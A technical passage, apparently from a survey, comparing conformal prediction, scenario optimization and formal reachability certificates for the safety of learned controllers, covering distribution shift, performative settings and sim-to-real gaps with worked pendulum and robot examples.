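The average guarantee also requires less of the data, because the scores need only be exchangeable, not independent. Suppose a workshop owns exactly 100 robots, measures the sensor error of 99 chosen at random, and wants a margin for the last one. If it uses the fifth-largest measured error as the margin, the last robot's error exceeds it with probability 5%. Claiming with high confidence that V is below 5% would make little sense here, because only one robot is left and V is either 0 or 1.

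### The same calculation in two languages

The margin c is also the solution of a scenario program:

minimize c, subject to Rᵢ ≤ c for all but k of the N paths.

O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, used this program to derive the conformal guarantees from scenario theory. The program has one variable, and every discarded score exceeds the final c, so the theorem for removing samples in batches holds with equality. V therefore follows a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k and mean (k + 1)/(N + 1). The pedestrian example has this distribution with k = 4 and N = 99.

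If an engineer leaves out the same k scores, both theories give the same margin and guarantee. Conformal users usually choose k so that V averages ε, while scenario users choose a smaller k so that V stays below ε with high confidence.

O'Sullivan and colleagues also derived the scenario bound on the mean violation probability, d/(N + 1), from conformal prediction. They add a new scenario to the N sampled ones, find the optimal design for all N + 1, and score each scenario by its constraint value f at that design. In a fully supported convex program, the design optimized for the original N scenarios violates the new one exactly when the new scenario's score is among the d largest, so the conformal guarantee gives the same bound as the earlier exchangeability argument.

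This derivation uses full conformal prediction, which recomputes every score for each possible new case. Lindemann and colleagues avoid it in their survey because it would require retraining the predictor for every possible outcome. The derivation also yields only the mean of V, not the binomial sum that gives scenario programs their high-confidence guarantee.

### Discarded samples as permitted exceptions

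Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, extended the second derivation to designs that discard samples. If the engineer discards k of N samples, and at most ζ of the others are needed to rebuild the design, then

E[V(θ)] ≤ (k + ζ)/(N + 1).

The proof again relies on exchangeability. If the design violates a new scenario, that scenario must be one of the k discarded samples or one of the ζ samples that determine the design in the enlarged batch.

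The proof doesn't require convexity, but it does require that removing any sample outside these two groups leaves the design unchanged. This condition can fail even in simple problems if ζ counts only the support constraints of the final program. For example, the shortest interval that contains all but one of the numbers 0, 9, 11 and 19 runs from 9 to 19 and discards 0. The number 11 is neither discarded nor an endpoint, but without it, the shortest interval that contains all but one of the remaining numbers runs from 0 to 9. The 11 therefore has to count towards ζ, which rises from 2 to 3.

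Removing support constraints in batches avoids this problem because each step depends only on the samples it removes. In the earlier five-variable example, where batch removal discarded 115 of 2,000 samples, Calafiore's bound limits the average risk to 120/2,001, or 6%. Calafiore notes that the result explains why discarded samples enter the bound but does not improve on the bound from existing scenario theory.

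### Dividing the risk over time steps

The pedestrian example gives each path a single score. An engineer can also set a separate margin for each time step and combine the guarantees. By Calafiore's rule, if the margin for step t fails with probability at most εₜ, with confidence 1 − βₜ, then the probability that at least one margin fails is at most Σεₜ, with confidence at least 1 − Σβₜ. The rule holds however the errors at different steps depend on each other.

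Calafiore tested three ways of dividing a total risk of 22% across four steps, using a slightly nonlinear system, a linear predictor and 120 calibration runs. A simple planner then chose the largest constant input that kept the predicted output plus the margin below a limit.

| Scores left out at steps 1 to 4 | Confidence | Average input | Average chance of breaking the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 93% | 0.349 | 1.7% |
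| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 91% | 0.333 | 1.2% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 93% | 0.237 | 0.25% |

Allowing more risk at later steps gave smaller margins there and let the planner use a larger input. In all three cases, a new run broke at least one margin about 6% of the time on average, far below the 22% limit. The limit is loose partly because it adds up the risks, which counts a run several times if it breaks several margins. If the engineer gave each run one score and left out the six worst runs, the Beta distribution would give a limit of about 9% with 93% confidence.

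If the single score is the largest error across all steps, late errors usually dominate and make the early margins too wide. Lindemann and colleagues solve this by dividing the error at each step by a typical error for that step, estimated from separate data. They compared this scaled score with an equal division of risk across steps for simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, with ε = 0.05 and 596 calibration paths. The equal division covered 99.4% of new paths on average, while the scaled score covered 94.6%, close to the intended 95%, with smaller regions. The equal division also needs at least 399 calibration paths to give finite margins, because each step may fail only 0.25% of the time.

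### Does conformal prediction need more data?

Dietrich and colleagues compared the methods on reachable sets for the Duffing oscillator. They fitted an ellipsoid to 1,500 endpoints, which gave a volume of about 19.5, then resized it using additional endpoints, with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹. The conformal counts in the table follow from the quantile formula.

| Endpoints for resizing | Left out by scenario program | Left out by conformal prediction | Reduction in volume |
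|---|---|---|---|
| 1,047 | 6 | 51 | 0.2 (scenario), 3.2 (conformal) |
| 72,347 | 3,231 | 3,616 | 2.6 (both, approximately) |

Dietrich and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction needs more data for a high-confidence guarantee. But the two sets in the first row have different guarantees. The conformal set has an average risk of 5%, and its risk stays below only about 10% with the stated confidence. The scenario set keeps its risk below 5% with that confidence, so it has to leave out fewer endpoints. (Six is also fewer than necessary, because it comes from the explicit formula. The exact binomial sum allows 15.)

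O'Sullivan and colleagues' result implies that leaving out the same number of endpoints would have produced the same set and guarantee. Either method needs at least 405 endpoints to certify 5% at this confidence. The extra data in the second row brings the average and the high-confidence bound closer together. Dietrich and colleagues also state conditions under which both methods return identical sets for the same ε, but these conditions have no usable solution for small β. Guaranteeing ε with high confidence always requires leaving out fewer samples than guaranteeing an average of ε.

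Lin and Bansal used the number of failures in a holdout test to set the error rate in their conformal guarantee for neural reachable tubes. Dietrich and colleagues point out that the conformal theorem requires the engineer to fix this rate before seeing the data. O'Sullivan and colleagues make the same objection to choosing the number of discarded samples after seeing the data.

To correct the error, Dietrich and colleagues divide β among all possible counts, from zero to the number of test endpoints. This weakens the conformal bound, which averaged 2.8% with 1,500 test endpoints, compared with 2.3% for holdout. With 15,000, the averages were 0.84% and 0.73%. Holdout doesn't need to divide β because the count never changes the set it tests.

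### One margin or many design variables

Dietrich and colleagues recommend holdout testing for a finished set and scenario optimization for designing and certifying a set together. They see conformal prediction mainly as a way to adjust a poor set. Lindemann and colleagues favour conformal prediction because it is simple, fast and works with any learned model. Holdout tests and one-variable scenario programs share these advantages, so the advantages are not a reason to prefer conformal prediction to either.

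A better argument for conformal methods is that researchers have developed a range of scores for them. For example, a second network can estimate how large the prediction error is likely to be in each situation. Dividing each error by this estimate gives wide margins for erratic pedestrians and narrow ones for predictable pedestrians. The overall guarantee holds even if the estimate is poor, but it does not hold separately for each kind of pedestrian. Researchers have also developed conformal methods for conditions that change after calibration.

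For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, the convex scenario theorem needs 643 samples to certify a design with ten variables. An engineer can instead design by any method, convex or not, and then use 270 fresh samples to set a single margin. Lindemann and colleagues cite evidence that this second approach takes fewer samples overall, but that depends on how many samples the design itself needs. The margin may also turn out too large for the plan to be feasible.

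*Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues, 2025) combines both steps in one linear program. Its prediction sets are zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat faces that can be at any angle, unlike the boxes that ordinary conformal methods produce when they treat each output separately. The method adds uncertain terms to a trained network, approximates their effect on the output as linear, and finds the smallest ranges for these terms that make the prediction sets cover the calibration data.

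In the experiments, the zonotopes were generally smaller than the boxes and covered a similar share of test data, but their guarantees were weaker because fitting them involves more decision variables. For several tasks with two outputs and 1,000 calibration points, the certified risk at 90% confidence was 2.0% for the zonotopes and 0.4% for the boxes. For a building-energy task with only about 77 calibration points, it was 25% for the zonotopes and 5% for the boxes. The comparison left out more flexible conformal methods, which need extra data to learn a shape.

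*Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) also calibrates several variables at once, and uses batch removal to keep the guarantee tight. Methods like these largely remove the distinction between calibration and design, and the number of variables chosen from the calibration data determines how much the guarantee weakens.

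## What happens when the samples do not match deployment?

Conformal prediction and the scenario approach both assume that future runs come from the same source as the samples. For the pendulum, this assumption can fail in four ways.

- The samples depend on each other. The engineer records one pendulum for an hour and counts each of its 72,000 time steps as a scenario.
- Conditions change over time. The engineer collects the samples in summer, but the pendulum has to run through the autumn storms while its hinge slowly rusts.
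- The controller changes the conditions. The engineer measures hinge friction under a gentle controller, then installs a network whose larger torques wear the hinge.
- The simulator is wrong. The simulated hinge turns smoothly but the real one sticks, so the same mass, starting angle and gusts lead to a different run.

In the first case, the engineer has fewer independent samples than the total number drawn. In the other three, the bound may be correct for the conditions the engineer sampled, but not for those the pendulum encounters in deployment.

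### Many time steps from one run

The rod moves little in a twentieth of a second, so consecutive steps are nearly identical. A standard remedy is to count only samples that are far enough apart to be nearly independent. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) traces this approach, called blocking, to a 1994 paper by Yu. Blocking works well when the dependence between samples fades quickly.

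Suppose the wind on a roof is either calm or stormy and switches with probability 5% between one ten-second run and the next. The engineer resets the rod before every run. Treating two runs k places apart as independent then changes the probability of any event by at most 0.9ᵏ/2. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the engineer can keep every 201st run and needs all 1,444 kept runs to pass. Independent runs would require only 1,375, but here half of β is reserved for the remaining dependence. The recording takes 34 days, and the guarantee still covers only this one pendulum.

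### Two corrections for a changed distribution

Let P be the distribution of the samples and Q the distribution in deployment. The total variation distance ρ is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. "The rod falls under design θ" is one such event, so

Q{failure} ≤ P{failure} + ρ ≤ ε + ρ.

The second correction applies if the density of Q is at most M times the density of P everywhere. Adding up the density over all scenarios in which θ fails gives

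Q{failure} ≤ M · P{failure} ≤ Mε.

Both corrections hold for every design at once, so they also cover a design chosen from the samples. The confidence remains 1 − β.

Suppose a finished network passes every test run and ρ = 0.02. The table shows the resulting bounds for β = 10⁻⁶.

| Test runs | ε | Bound in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,375 | 1% | 3% |
| 13,809 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 138,149 | 0.01% | 2.01% |

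At ε = 0.001, the shift accounts for almost the whole bound. Ten times as many runs lower the bound by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and no number of runs can bring it below 2%, which requires better knowledge of the deployment conditions.

Neither correction is always tighter. If 2% of deployment runs take place in storms that the samples never included, then ρ = 0.02 and no finite M exists, so only the total variation correction gives a bound. For ε = 0.001 that bound is 2.1%, which is nearly exact if every storm topples the rod. But if the engineer samples masses uniformly between 1 and 3 kilograms and the deployed masses are uniform between 2 and 3, then M = 2 and ρ = 0.5. For the same ε, the density correction gives 0.2% and the total variation correction gives 50.1%.

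The density ratio can become very large when many random quantities change. If the 200 gusts are independent and each has a density ratio of up to 1.05, the ratio for the whole run can reach 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. The density correction is therefore most useful when only a few quantities shift, such as mass or starting angle.

The engineer can offset M, unlike ρ, by drawing more samples and certifying ε/M instead of ε. *On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, 2024) studies scenario programs under this assumption. For a convex program with ten variables, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, M = 3 raises the explicit sample size from 953 to 2,858. An engineer who doesn't know which of three roofs the pendulum will stand on can draw each scenario from a roof chosen uniformly at random. The density for any one roof is then at most three times the sampling density.

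### Conditions that drift

If conditions change gradually, recent runs resemble the next run more closely than old ones do, but there are fewer of them. Suppose the runs are independent and the controller's failure probability changes by at most τ from one run to the next. If the next run fails with probability v, the i-th most recent run had a failure probability of at least v − iτ. The last N runs therefore all pass with probability at most exp(−Nv + τN(N + 1)/2). If they do all pass, then with confidence 1 − β

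v ≤ ln(1/β)/N + τ(N + 1)/2.

As N grows, the first term falls and the second rises. For τ = β = 10⁻⁶, the best choice is about 5,257 runs, which gives a bound of 0.53%. Using the last 100,000 runs gives a bound of 5%, even if none of them failed. The engineer has to choose N before looking at the results and justify the value of τ.

### Designing for a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimization looks for a design that performs best under the worst distribution in a chosen set, called the ambiguity set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on inventories. Early ambiguity sets contained every distribution with given moments, such as a given mean and variance. These sets include implausible distributions, because very different distributions can have the same moments. Many later sets contain all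 distributions within some distance of a reference distribution, usually that of the recorded data.

If sampling error is the only concern, the engineer can shrink this distance as more data is collected. When the distribution shifts from P to Q in deployment, more data from P moves the reference closer to P, not to Q, so the distance has to stay large enough to include Q.

Madhusudanarao and Singh describe an earlier scenario program that uses the Prohorov distance. If this distance between the sampling distribution P and the deployment distribution Q is at most r, sampled and deployed scenarios can be paired so that the probability of a pair differing by more than r is at most r. The program requires the design to pass every scenario within r of a sampled one. If the probability that the design fails for some scenario within r of a new draw from P is at most ε, the risk in deployment is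 at most ε + r.

This covers small changes to every gust, which can make the total variation distance large. But each sample then imposes infinitely many constraints. For the pendulum, the engineer would have to search 203 dimensions for the worst gust sequence near each sampled one. The stricter requirement also makes the design more cautious, whether or not the shift occurs.

### Weighted, robust and adaptive conformal prediction

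Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration error by the density ratio between Q and P. Suppose heavy pendulums make up 10% of 1,000 calibration runs but half of those in deployment. Each heavy run then has a weight of 5 and each light run 5/9. By a standard rule of thumb, the weighted data are about as informative as 360 equally weighted runs.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured the effect of such a mismatch on a system that answers user queries or abstains. When the share of out-of-scope queries rose to 30%, the precision of its answers fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting restored it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of queries.

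Weighting also requires that the same input still leads to the same distribution of outcomes. If the hinge rusts while masses and starting angles stay the same, weights based on mass and angle are all 1 and correct nothing, so the engineer needs fresh runs. Recalibrating the query system on fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% after a 5% shift of this kind, but roughly halved the share of queries answered. After a 10% shift, the recalibrated system answered no queries.

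Robust conformal prediction assumes only a limit, ρ, on the size of the shift and widens the margin to cover it. If ρ = 0.02 and the permitted average error rate is 5%, the engineer calibrates for 3%. With 99 recorded errors, the margin is the third-largest error instead of the fifth-largest. If ρ is 0.05 or more, no finite margin works.

Adaptive conformal prediction assumes nothing about the distribution, but needs to observe the outcome after every prediction. It adjusts the error level it uses for the next prediction by

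εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + g(ε − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the last prediction set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and g is a step size. A miss lowers the level and so widens the next set. If the level falls to zero or below, the set includes every possible outcome, so the next prediction can't miss.

With ε = 0.05 and g = 0.01, adding up the updates gives at most 0.05T + 5.95 misses in T steps. Over a long period, the miss rate is therefore at most about 5%, however conditions change. But the limit allows 15 misses in one 200-step pendulum run, and one miss may be enough for the rod to fall. A set that includes every outcome may also leave the planner with no safe action.

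The update is the same size after a near miss as after a disaster. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore increases the correction in proportion to the damage when a miss coincides with a broken limit. The method bounds the long-run average damage as well as the frequency of violations, but it still offers no guarantee for an individual run.

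### When the controller changes the distribution

If a design affects the scenarios it will face, certifying it on old samples is not enough. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, iteratively search for a design that is optimal under the conditions it creates, which they call a performative solution.

1. Deploy the current design.
2. Draw scenarios from the conditions that result.
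3. Solve the scenario program for these scenarios, deploy the new design and repeat.

The loop settles if changing the deployed design by one unit changes the next optimal design by at most K units, with K below 1. Suppose the pendulum's motor needs a torque limit of 2 + 0.5θ after running with a limit of θ, because larger torques wear the hinge. Starting from 2, the limit becomes 3, then 3.5, then 3.75, and approaches 4. If the factor were 1.2 instead of 0.5, the limit would become 4.4, then 7.28, and keep growing. K is small when the controller has little effect on its environment and the optimization problem has a sharply defined optimum.

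Until the loop settles, each design's guarantee covers only the conditions the previous design created. Zhu and Han assume that the failure probability of any fixed design changes by at most L per unit of change in the deployed design. By the same reasoning as for total variation, the risk of a new design is then at most ε plus L times its distance from the previous one.

Their convergence proof also assumes that the scenario solution approaches the optimum of the chance-constrained problem as the number of samples grows. This is generally false if every sample remains a constraint. In the earlier example with uniform random numbers, the smallest value that covers 80% of cases is 0.8, but the largest of N samples approaches 1. The loop may still converge, but to a more cautious design than the theorem describes. Discarding a suitable share of the samples would reduce this gap.

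The only experiment simulates a filter for harmful prompts to a language model, with attackers who rewrite their prompts after each update. The filter and the prompts settled after a few rounds. But the published formula for the attackers' response moves harmful prompts further towards the side the filter blocks, which makes them easier to catch. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about real attackers, and it doesn't test a controller.

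### Updating a plan around people who react to it

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) provides a guarantee for every round of policy updates, not just the last. In its main example, a car plans a route past a pedestrian who moves away from the car. The car stays outside a safety radius r around the pedestrian's predicted path, and the first radius must be large enough to be safe.

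In each round, the car drives its route many times. Calibration on the recorded paths gives a radius q that is valid for this route. But a smaller radius would lead to a new route closer to the pedestrian, who would then react differently. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that changing the radius by one metre changes the pedestrian's path by at most κ metres. The new radius r′ must then satisfy

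r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

If q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). With r = 2 metres, q = 0.8 and κ = 0.25, the new radius is 1.04 metres.

The theorem guarantees convergence, up to sampling error, when κ is below 1/3. This condition also covers rounds in which the radius has to grow. If the radius starts too large and q is exact, the radius only shrinks, and its distance from the final value is multiplied by at most 2κ/(1 + κ) each round, so any κ below 1 is enough.

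In simulation, with 1,000 drives per round, the radius shrank and settled near 0.78 metres while coverage stayed at the 90% target. Recalibrating without the extra margin worked badly because the car at first kept far from the pedestrian and barely disturbed them, so q was small. The next route passed much closer, and almost none of the new paths stayed within the radius.

In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others and its radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre. κ was 0.6, which is outside the theorem's condition, but the radius only needed to shrink. No collisions occurred under any method, including those without the extra margin, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions. So the simulation does not show that the margin is necessary for safety.

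Each round's guarantee holds with 95% confidence, so a guarantee covering all the rounds together would again have to divide β among them. Collecting a thousand drives per round is also much harder with real pedestrians.

### When the simulator is wrong

A safety margin can cover errors in the simulator. Let f_sim and f_real be the requirement values for the same scenario in the simulator and on hardware. Suppose that f_real is at most f_sim + η with probability at least 1 − γ. The engineer tightens the simulated requirement to f_sim ≤ −η and certifies it at risk level ε. A real run can then fail only if the simulated run breaks the tightened requirement or the gap exceeds η, so

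P{f_real > 0} ≤ ε + γ.

With η = 4 degrees, for example, the simulated rod has to stay within 26 degrees.

To estimate η and γ, the engineer runs the real pendulum, measures every quantity in the scenario, and replays the scenario in the simulator with the same controller. The gap for each pair of real and simulated runs is the largest real lean minus the largest simulated lean. If η is the largest gap in 299 independent pairs, then γ is 1% with 95% confidence by the zero-failure bound. The confidence parameter of the combined guarantee is the sum of those for the gap estimate and the simulated test.

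But the 299 real runs also test the controller directly. If the rod stays within 30 degrees in all of them, they show without a simulator that the real risk is at most 1%, with the same confidence. Measuring the gap between simulation and reality is worthwhile only if the measurement also applies to other controllers or conditions.

### How far does a measured gap carry?

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured the gap between a simple model and real robots in a way that they could use for many controllers. They sent the robots to random positions, gave them random commands and compared their movement over one short step with the model's prediction. For small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a remotely accessible laboratory, the largest gap in 600 observations was 0.198, in a measure that combines metres and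 radians. With 95% confidence, a new gap is smaller than this with probability at least 99.5%. For a four-legged robot, 100 observations gave a corresponding probability of 97%.

They then added random errors up to this size to every simulated step and tried at least ten controllers for each robot, searching for ones that passed 300 simulated runs. The chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 further hardware runs with the wheeled robots and all ten with the four-legged robot. By the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence, the failure probability is at most 7.2% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the four-legged robot.

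The gap estimate does not give a better bound for a whole run, because a simulated run has up to 200 steps and 200 times 0.5% is 100%. The simulated errors are also independent from step to step, while a real robot may always drift to the same side. If nothing corrects them, 200 errors of size g in one direction add up to 200g, but independent errors drawn uniformly between −g and g typically add up to about 8g. A stricter test would use the worst sequence of errors within the measured limit.

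In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) let the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator depend on the state and the command. They did not compare the model with hardware. A controller designed as if the simulator had no randomness caused 44 collisions in 1,000 simulated runs of a wheeled robot. A controller designed with the new gap estimate caused none, so the collision probability from the tested starting position is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

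The theorem covers only the average trajectory, with a stated probability of 95.95%. The average is a poor measure of safety for the pendulum, because if the rod falls to the left in half the runs and to the right in the other half, its average position is upright. The stated probability is also too high, because the proof bounds the error for one state and command at a time but needs all of these bounds to hold at once.

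A gap estimate applies to the conditions in which the engineer measured it. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) found that the measured gap of a four-legged robot can differ between environments, so a value from one floor may be wrong for another. Success in simulation alone is also an unreliable guide, since one of Curcio and colleagues' networks succeeded in simulation but not on the physical cart.

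The corrections for a changed distribution also apply to the gap, but they require a limit on how different the new conditions can be. The engineer can instead sample the conditions themselves. If the pendulum will stand on many roofs, each randomly chosen roof counts as one sample, like each room in Mei and colleagues' calibration. If η is set to the largest gap on five roofs, then, with 95% confidence, the probability that the gap on a new roof exceeds η is at most 45%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 roofs.

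## How do sampled guarantees compare with formal reachability certificates?

Testing 59 roofs can show that few roofs are dangerous, but no finite number of tests can rule out a dangerous one. A formal reachability certificate proves, relative to a model, that no trajectory from a given set of states reaches an unsafe state. To get one for the pendulum, the engineer needs the pendulum's equations, bounds on everything uncertain in them, and the network's weights.

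### Following a set instead of a state

A simulator follows one state at a time, while a formal tool follows a whole set of states.

1. Take every starting state the engineer wants to cover, such as all angles within 10 degrees of upright.
2. Compute a range that contains every torque the network can output for these states.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the rod can reach by the next command, for any of these torques and any gust up to the assumed limit.
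4. Check that this set does not touch the unsafe region, then return to step 2 with the new set.

The exact reachable sets usually have shapes that a computer cannot store, so the tool uses simpler sets, called enclosures, that contain them. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a common construction. The tool approximates the nonlinear step from one state to the next with a polynomial q and computes a bound r on the error over the whole current enclosure. The next enclosure is the set of all points q(x) + e, where x is in the current enclosure and e is at most r in size. If an enclosure contains every state reachable at its step, the next one does too, so by induction they all do.

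If all 200 enclosures miss the unsafe region, the rod is safe at every step of every run the model allows. Many tools also enclose the motion between commands. If an enclosure overlaps the unsafe region, the result is "unknown", because the overlap may contain only states that the rod never reaches.

Hamilton–Jacobi methods can also prove safety under the worst disturbance, but only for systems with few state variables. They do this by solving the differential equation for the value function that DeepReach approximates.

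### Why enclosures grow

An enclosure can grow even when the true set shrinks. Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1, the network outputs −0.5x, and the next state is x plus this output. The true next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that stores only ranges adds the range of x to the range of the output and gets −1.5 to 1.5, because it doesn't record that the output depends on x. After ten steps, its range is about −58 to 58, while the true range is about −0.001 to 0.001. Better tools track this dependence, but they still have to simplify their sets from time to time.

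Approximating nonlinear functions adds further error. Most tools use Taylor polynomials, which match a function at the centre of the set and can be far off at its edges. Xie and Alanwar give the example of a sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks, for inputs between −4 and 4. Its values lie between 0 and 1, but the error of the degree-10 Taylor polynomial reaches 3.46, and higher degrees make it worse. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which fits the whole interval, has an error of 0.0004. Xie and Alanwar turned some "unknown" results into proofs by using Chebyshev polynomials. The Taylor method works worst on steep sigmoids near their midpoint, which is often where a controller switches from one action to another.

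Each enclosure is the starting set for the next step, so errors accumulate over the horizon. Larger networks add more approximations per step. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) calls propagating a set through the network the central difficulty of this kind of verification. The usual remedy is to split the starting set into small pieces and propagate each one separately. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as with the grids used for Lipschitz margins.

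### What the tools can verify in 2026

An annual competition runs these tools on the same problems and hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The networks have fewer than 1,000 neurons and at most five hidden layers. The table shows selected results for three of the tools.

| Problem | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
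|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | Verified, 4 s | Verified, 0.6 s | Verified, 4 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | Unknown | Verified, 67 s | Verified, 14 min |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | Verified, 7 min | Verified, 2 min | Not verified |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | Verified, 2 s | Verified, 22 s | Verified, 8 s |
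| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Verified, 33 s | Verified, 58 min | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Unknown | No result | Unknown |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 500 | Smaller set only | Unknown | No result |

At least one tool proved or disproved the requirement in 10 of the 12 benchmarks, one of them in simplified form. To disprove a requirement, the tools typically simulate runs until one fails, then confirm the failure with a rigorous enclosure.

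Difficulty depends on more than the number of state variables. CORA verified the quadrotor in half a minute, but no tool solved the docking problem, whose safety limit is a nonlinear function of position and speed. CORA's simulations of the spacecraft looked stable, but its enclosure of the reachable states grew uncontrollably. The cart-pole problem is hard because the controller acts 50 times a second for ten seconds. CORA solved it only after shrinking the range of each starting variable to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only for starting ranges a hundredth of the original width in each of six variables.

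The training method also affects verification time. The two navigation networks are the same size, but CORA verified the one trained on whole sets of states about 180 times faster than the one trained on single points.

All 12 benchmarks also appeared in the 2025 round, and the returning tools gave essentially the same verdicts. The main progress was in speed. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum, for example, fell from 40 minutes to 14.

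Some verdicts depend on details of the model. Three of the tools proved the single-pendulum controller safe with 20 updates a second. The fourth, immrax, models the network as adjusting its output continuously, and it found that the controller breaks its requirement. In an aircraft benchmark, the pilot may respond to the network's advice with any of several accelerations, but the tools assumed a fixed rule for choosing one. For one starting climb rate, the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but not if the pilot always picks the one that brings them closer.

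### Every case in a model or most cases in practice

| | Formal certificate | Sampling-based guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | Every starting state and disturbance within stated limits | All but a share ε of scenarios drawn from P, with confidence 1 − β |
| What the engineer needs | Equations, limits and network weights | Independent runs from a simulator or hardware |
| What raises the cost | State variables, horizon, network size, nonlinearity | A smaller ε and, much more slowly, a smaller β |
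| What can invalidate it | A wrong model or a disturbance beyond the limits | A different distribution in deployment or a misleading batch |
| Result if the check fails | Often "unknown" | A failing run that the engineer can study |

JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor, but its simulations indicated that the controller works. If 1,375 random runs produced no failures, an engineer could bound the risk of failure at 1% with β = 10⁻⁶.

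A formal certificate also implies a bound on the risk V(θ). If a tool proves that every scenario in some set is safe, the risk is at most the probability that a new scenario falls outside that set. Suppose the pendulum's 200 gusts are independent and follow a bell curve, and a tool proves safety for gusts up to four standard deviations. About 1.3% of runs contain a stronger gust, so the proof gives a weaker risk bound than 1,375 passing runs. At five standard deviations the bound falls to about 0.01%, and matching it would take roughly 120,000 passing runs. These figures depend on the bell curve being accurate for rare gusts, which is hard to check.

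### A small probability can hide a large distance

Sampling can also estimate the reachable set itself, but an estimate that misses only a small probability can still be far from the true set. Suppose 0.5% of runs end with the rod flat, at 90 degrees from upright, and the rest end within 5 degrees of upright. A set that covers only the states within 5 degrees satisfies a 1% risk bound, yet some reachable states lie 85 degrees outside it.

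Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, asked how many runs it takes to rule out such errors. They measured accuracy by the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. They made four assumptions.

- The starting state alone determines the run, so there are no random disturbances. A closed loop with a fixed controller qualifies.
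- The equations of motion have Lipschitz constant L. The distance between two runs then grows by a factor of at most e^(LT) in time T.
- Every point less than r₀ from the outside of the starting set has only one nearest point there. This rules out thin spikes and sharp corners, so even an ordinary box does not qualify.
- The sampling density is never below a fraction ρ of the uniform density.

Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. A patch of the reachable set with radius r contains the endpoints of all runs that start within e^(−LT)r of some starting state. These starting states have a probability of at least ρ(e^(−LT)r/2R)ⁿ. Covering the reachable set with small patches and bounding the probability that any of them receives no endpoint gives a sufficient number of runs:

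N ≥ (4ⁿ/ρ)(e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ [ln(8ⁿ(e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ) + ln(1/β)].

With confidence 1 − β, every reachable state is then within r of a sampled endpoint. The estimate must also not extend too far beyond the true set, and how far it extends depends on how the engineer builds it.

Liu and colleagues also prove that no method based only on independent endpoints can avoid this growth in the worst case. For suitable r and r₀, if

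N < ½(e^(LT)R/2r)ⁿ ln(1/(2β)),

every such method has an error above r with probability greater than β on at least one allowed problem. The proof uses two starting sets, each a ball with a small hole in a different place. The motion stretches everything by e^(LT), so each hole grows to a radius of just over 2r. An accurate estimate would reveal which hole is present, but the data cannot settle this unless a sample lands where one of the two sets has its hole.

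The table shows both numbers for LT = 1, R/r = 10, ρ = 1 and β = 0.05.

| State variables | Fewer runs fail in the worst case | Enough to come within r of every reachable state | Passing runs for a 1% risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 213 | 163,000 | 299 |
| 4 | 39,000 | 3.4 billion | 299 |
| 6 | 7.3 million | 5.8 × 10¹³ | 299 |
| 12 | 4.6 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 299 |

The last column stays the same because a risk bound does not restrict where the missed states are. The second and third columns differ widely, so the theory establishes how the number of runs grows with e^(LT)/r, but not the number itself.

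The lower bound describes the worst case. Many controllers bring runs closer together, and the number of runs needed may then be much smaller. The two problems in the proof differ only in their starting sets, which an engineer usually knows, so the proof does not rule out that a method using this knowledge could need fewer runs. The bound also does not apply to methods that choose each new starting state based on earlier results.

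Liu and colleagues tested one such adaptive method on simulated robot arms with two, three and four links. They fitted a straight line to log error against the log of the number of runs, so a slope closer to zero means the error falls more slowly as runs are added. The last two columns follow from these slopes.

| State variables | Slope, uniform sampling | Slope, adaptive sampling | Increase in runs to halve the error, uniform | Increase in runs to halve the error, adaptive |
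|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.281 | −0.354 | 12 times | 7 times |
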